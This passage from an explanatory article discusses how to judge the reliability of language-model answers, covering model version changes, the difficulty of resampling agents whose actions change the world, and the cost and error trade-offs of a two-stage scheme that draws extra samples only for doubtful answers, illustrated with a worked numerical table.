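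A smaller change can have a similar effect. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing a fixed version of a model where one is available, but providers eventually withdraw those too. For example, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the chat version of GPT-5.2 on 10 August 2026.

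Changes to the model also affect single-answer methods. A new version may state its confidence differently, and an external judge may need new labelled answers to recalibrate its scores. But a score computed when the model gave the answer still applies to that answer. A developer who expects to need agreement scores later can store a few extra samples while the model is still available.

Agents are harder to test repeatedly because their actions change the world. An agent can't approve a refund five times to test its consistency, since the customer would receive five payments. In a sample prompt in its GPT-5.6 guide, OpenAI tells the model not to repeat completed tool calls. Rabanser and colleagues could run each customer-service task five times because τ-bench simulates the customer and the airline.

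Developers can avoid part of this problem by sampling the agent's decisions before it acts on them. For example, the application could ask the agent five times what to do about a refund and approve the payment only if the answers agree. This works for one step, but in a task with twenty steps, the second step depends on the result of the first, so comparing complete runs requires a simulation or some way to undo each action.

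Even an agent that only reads can give misleading results when it runs again. If it looks up a share price twice, the answers may differ because the price has moved. Repeating the question in the same conversation can also create false agreement, because the model's input then includes its earlier answer. By default, GPT-5.6 models also receive any available hidden reasoning from earlier turns. A valid second sample therefore needs a new conversation with the same instructions and documents.

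### Sampling only the doubtful answers

A developer doesn't have to use the same number of samples for every question. In a two-stage scheme, a single-answer score ranks all the answers, and only the most doubtful get more samples. If a share $q$ of the questions gets $k$ extra answers, the average number of answers per question is

$$1+qk.$$

If only the most doubtful 20% of questions get four extra answers, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 answers per question, compared with 5 if every question gets them. At $0.10 per answer, a million questions cost $180,000 instead of $500,000.

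The effect on errors depends on how many of them are among the low-scoring answers. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the 200 answers with the lowest scores include 60 of the 100 errors. The developer samples more answers to these 200 questions and withholds an answer if the samples disagree, which happens for 40 of the 60 wrong answers and 40 of the 140 right ones. If the developer also sampled the other 800 questions, the samples would disagree for 20 of the 40 wrong answers and 40 of the 760 right ones.

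| Scheme | Answers generated | Cost | Right answers withheld | Errors among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Show everything** | 1,000 | $100 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| **Withhold the 200 lowest scores** | 1,000 | $100 | 140 | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| **Two stages** | 1,800 | $180 | 40 | 60 of 920 (6.5%) |
| **Five samples for every question** | 5,000 | $500 | 80 | 40 of 860 (4.7%) |

In this invented case, the second stage returns 100 right answers that the single-answer filter would have withheld, but it also lets 20 errors back in and finds none that the first stage missed. Sampling every question instead of using two stages catches 20 more errors for another $320, or $16 per additional error, but withholds 40 more right answers.

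The scheme can fail if the first score is the same for most answers. With Gemma 4 31B, nearly every answer has a stated confidence of 100, so the developer has to pick most of the doubtful fifth at random. Errors that the model makes every time will usually get past both stages, unless the first stage uses a trained judge.

The figure of 1.8 also assumes all answers cost the same. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so doubtful questions may cost more to answer. If their answers take 10,000 tokens and the others take 5,000, the two-stage scheme costs about 2.3 times as much as answering each question once.

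Four extra answers per doubtful question may be more than necessary. With one each, the average falls to 1.2 answers per question. Wang and Zhang also mention using the uncertainty score to control how long a model reasons. The developer could generate one more answer to a doubtful question at a higher reasoning effort, which might correct an error as well as reveal it.

### Where the argument holds

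Judging a single answer is strictly necessary only when nobody can ask the question again under the original conditions, as with old transcripts, withdrawn models and actions an agent has already taken. If the model didn't state its confidence at the time, an external judge or a person has to assess the answer.

A single-answer score is also the sensible default for services that answer huge numbers of questions where errors do little harm, and for replies that take effect within a second or two. If time allows, these services can draw extra samples for doubtful questions.

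Cost is a weak reason to rely on one answer for a law firm that checks a few hundred contracts overnight. At the prices above, a second answer about each of 300 contracts would cost at most $108 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably less than the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time.
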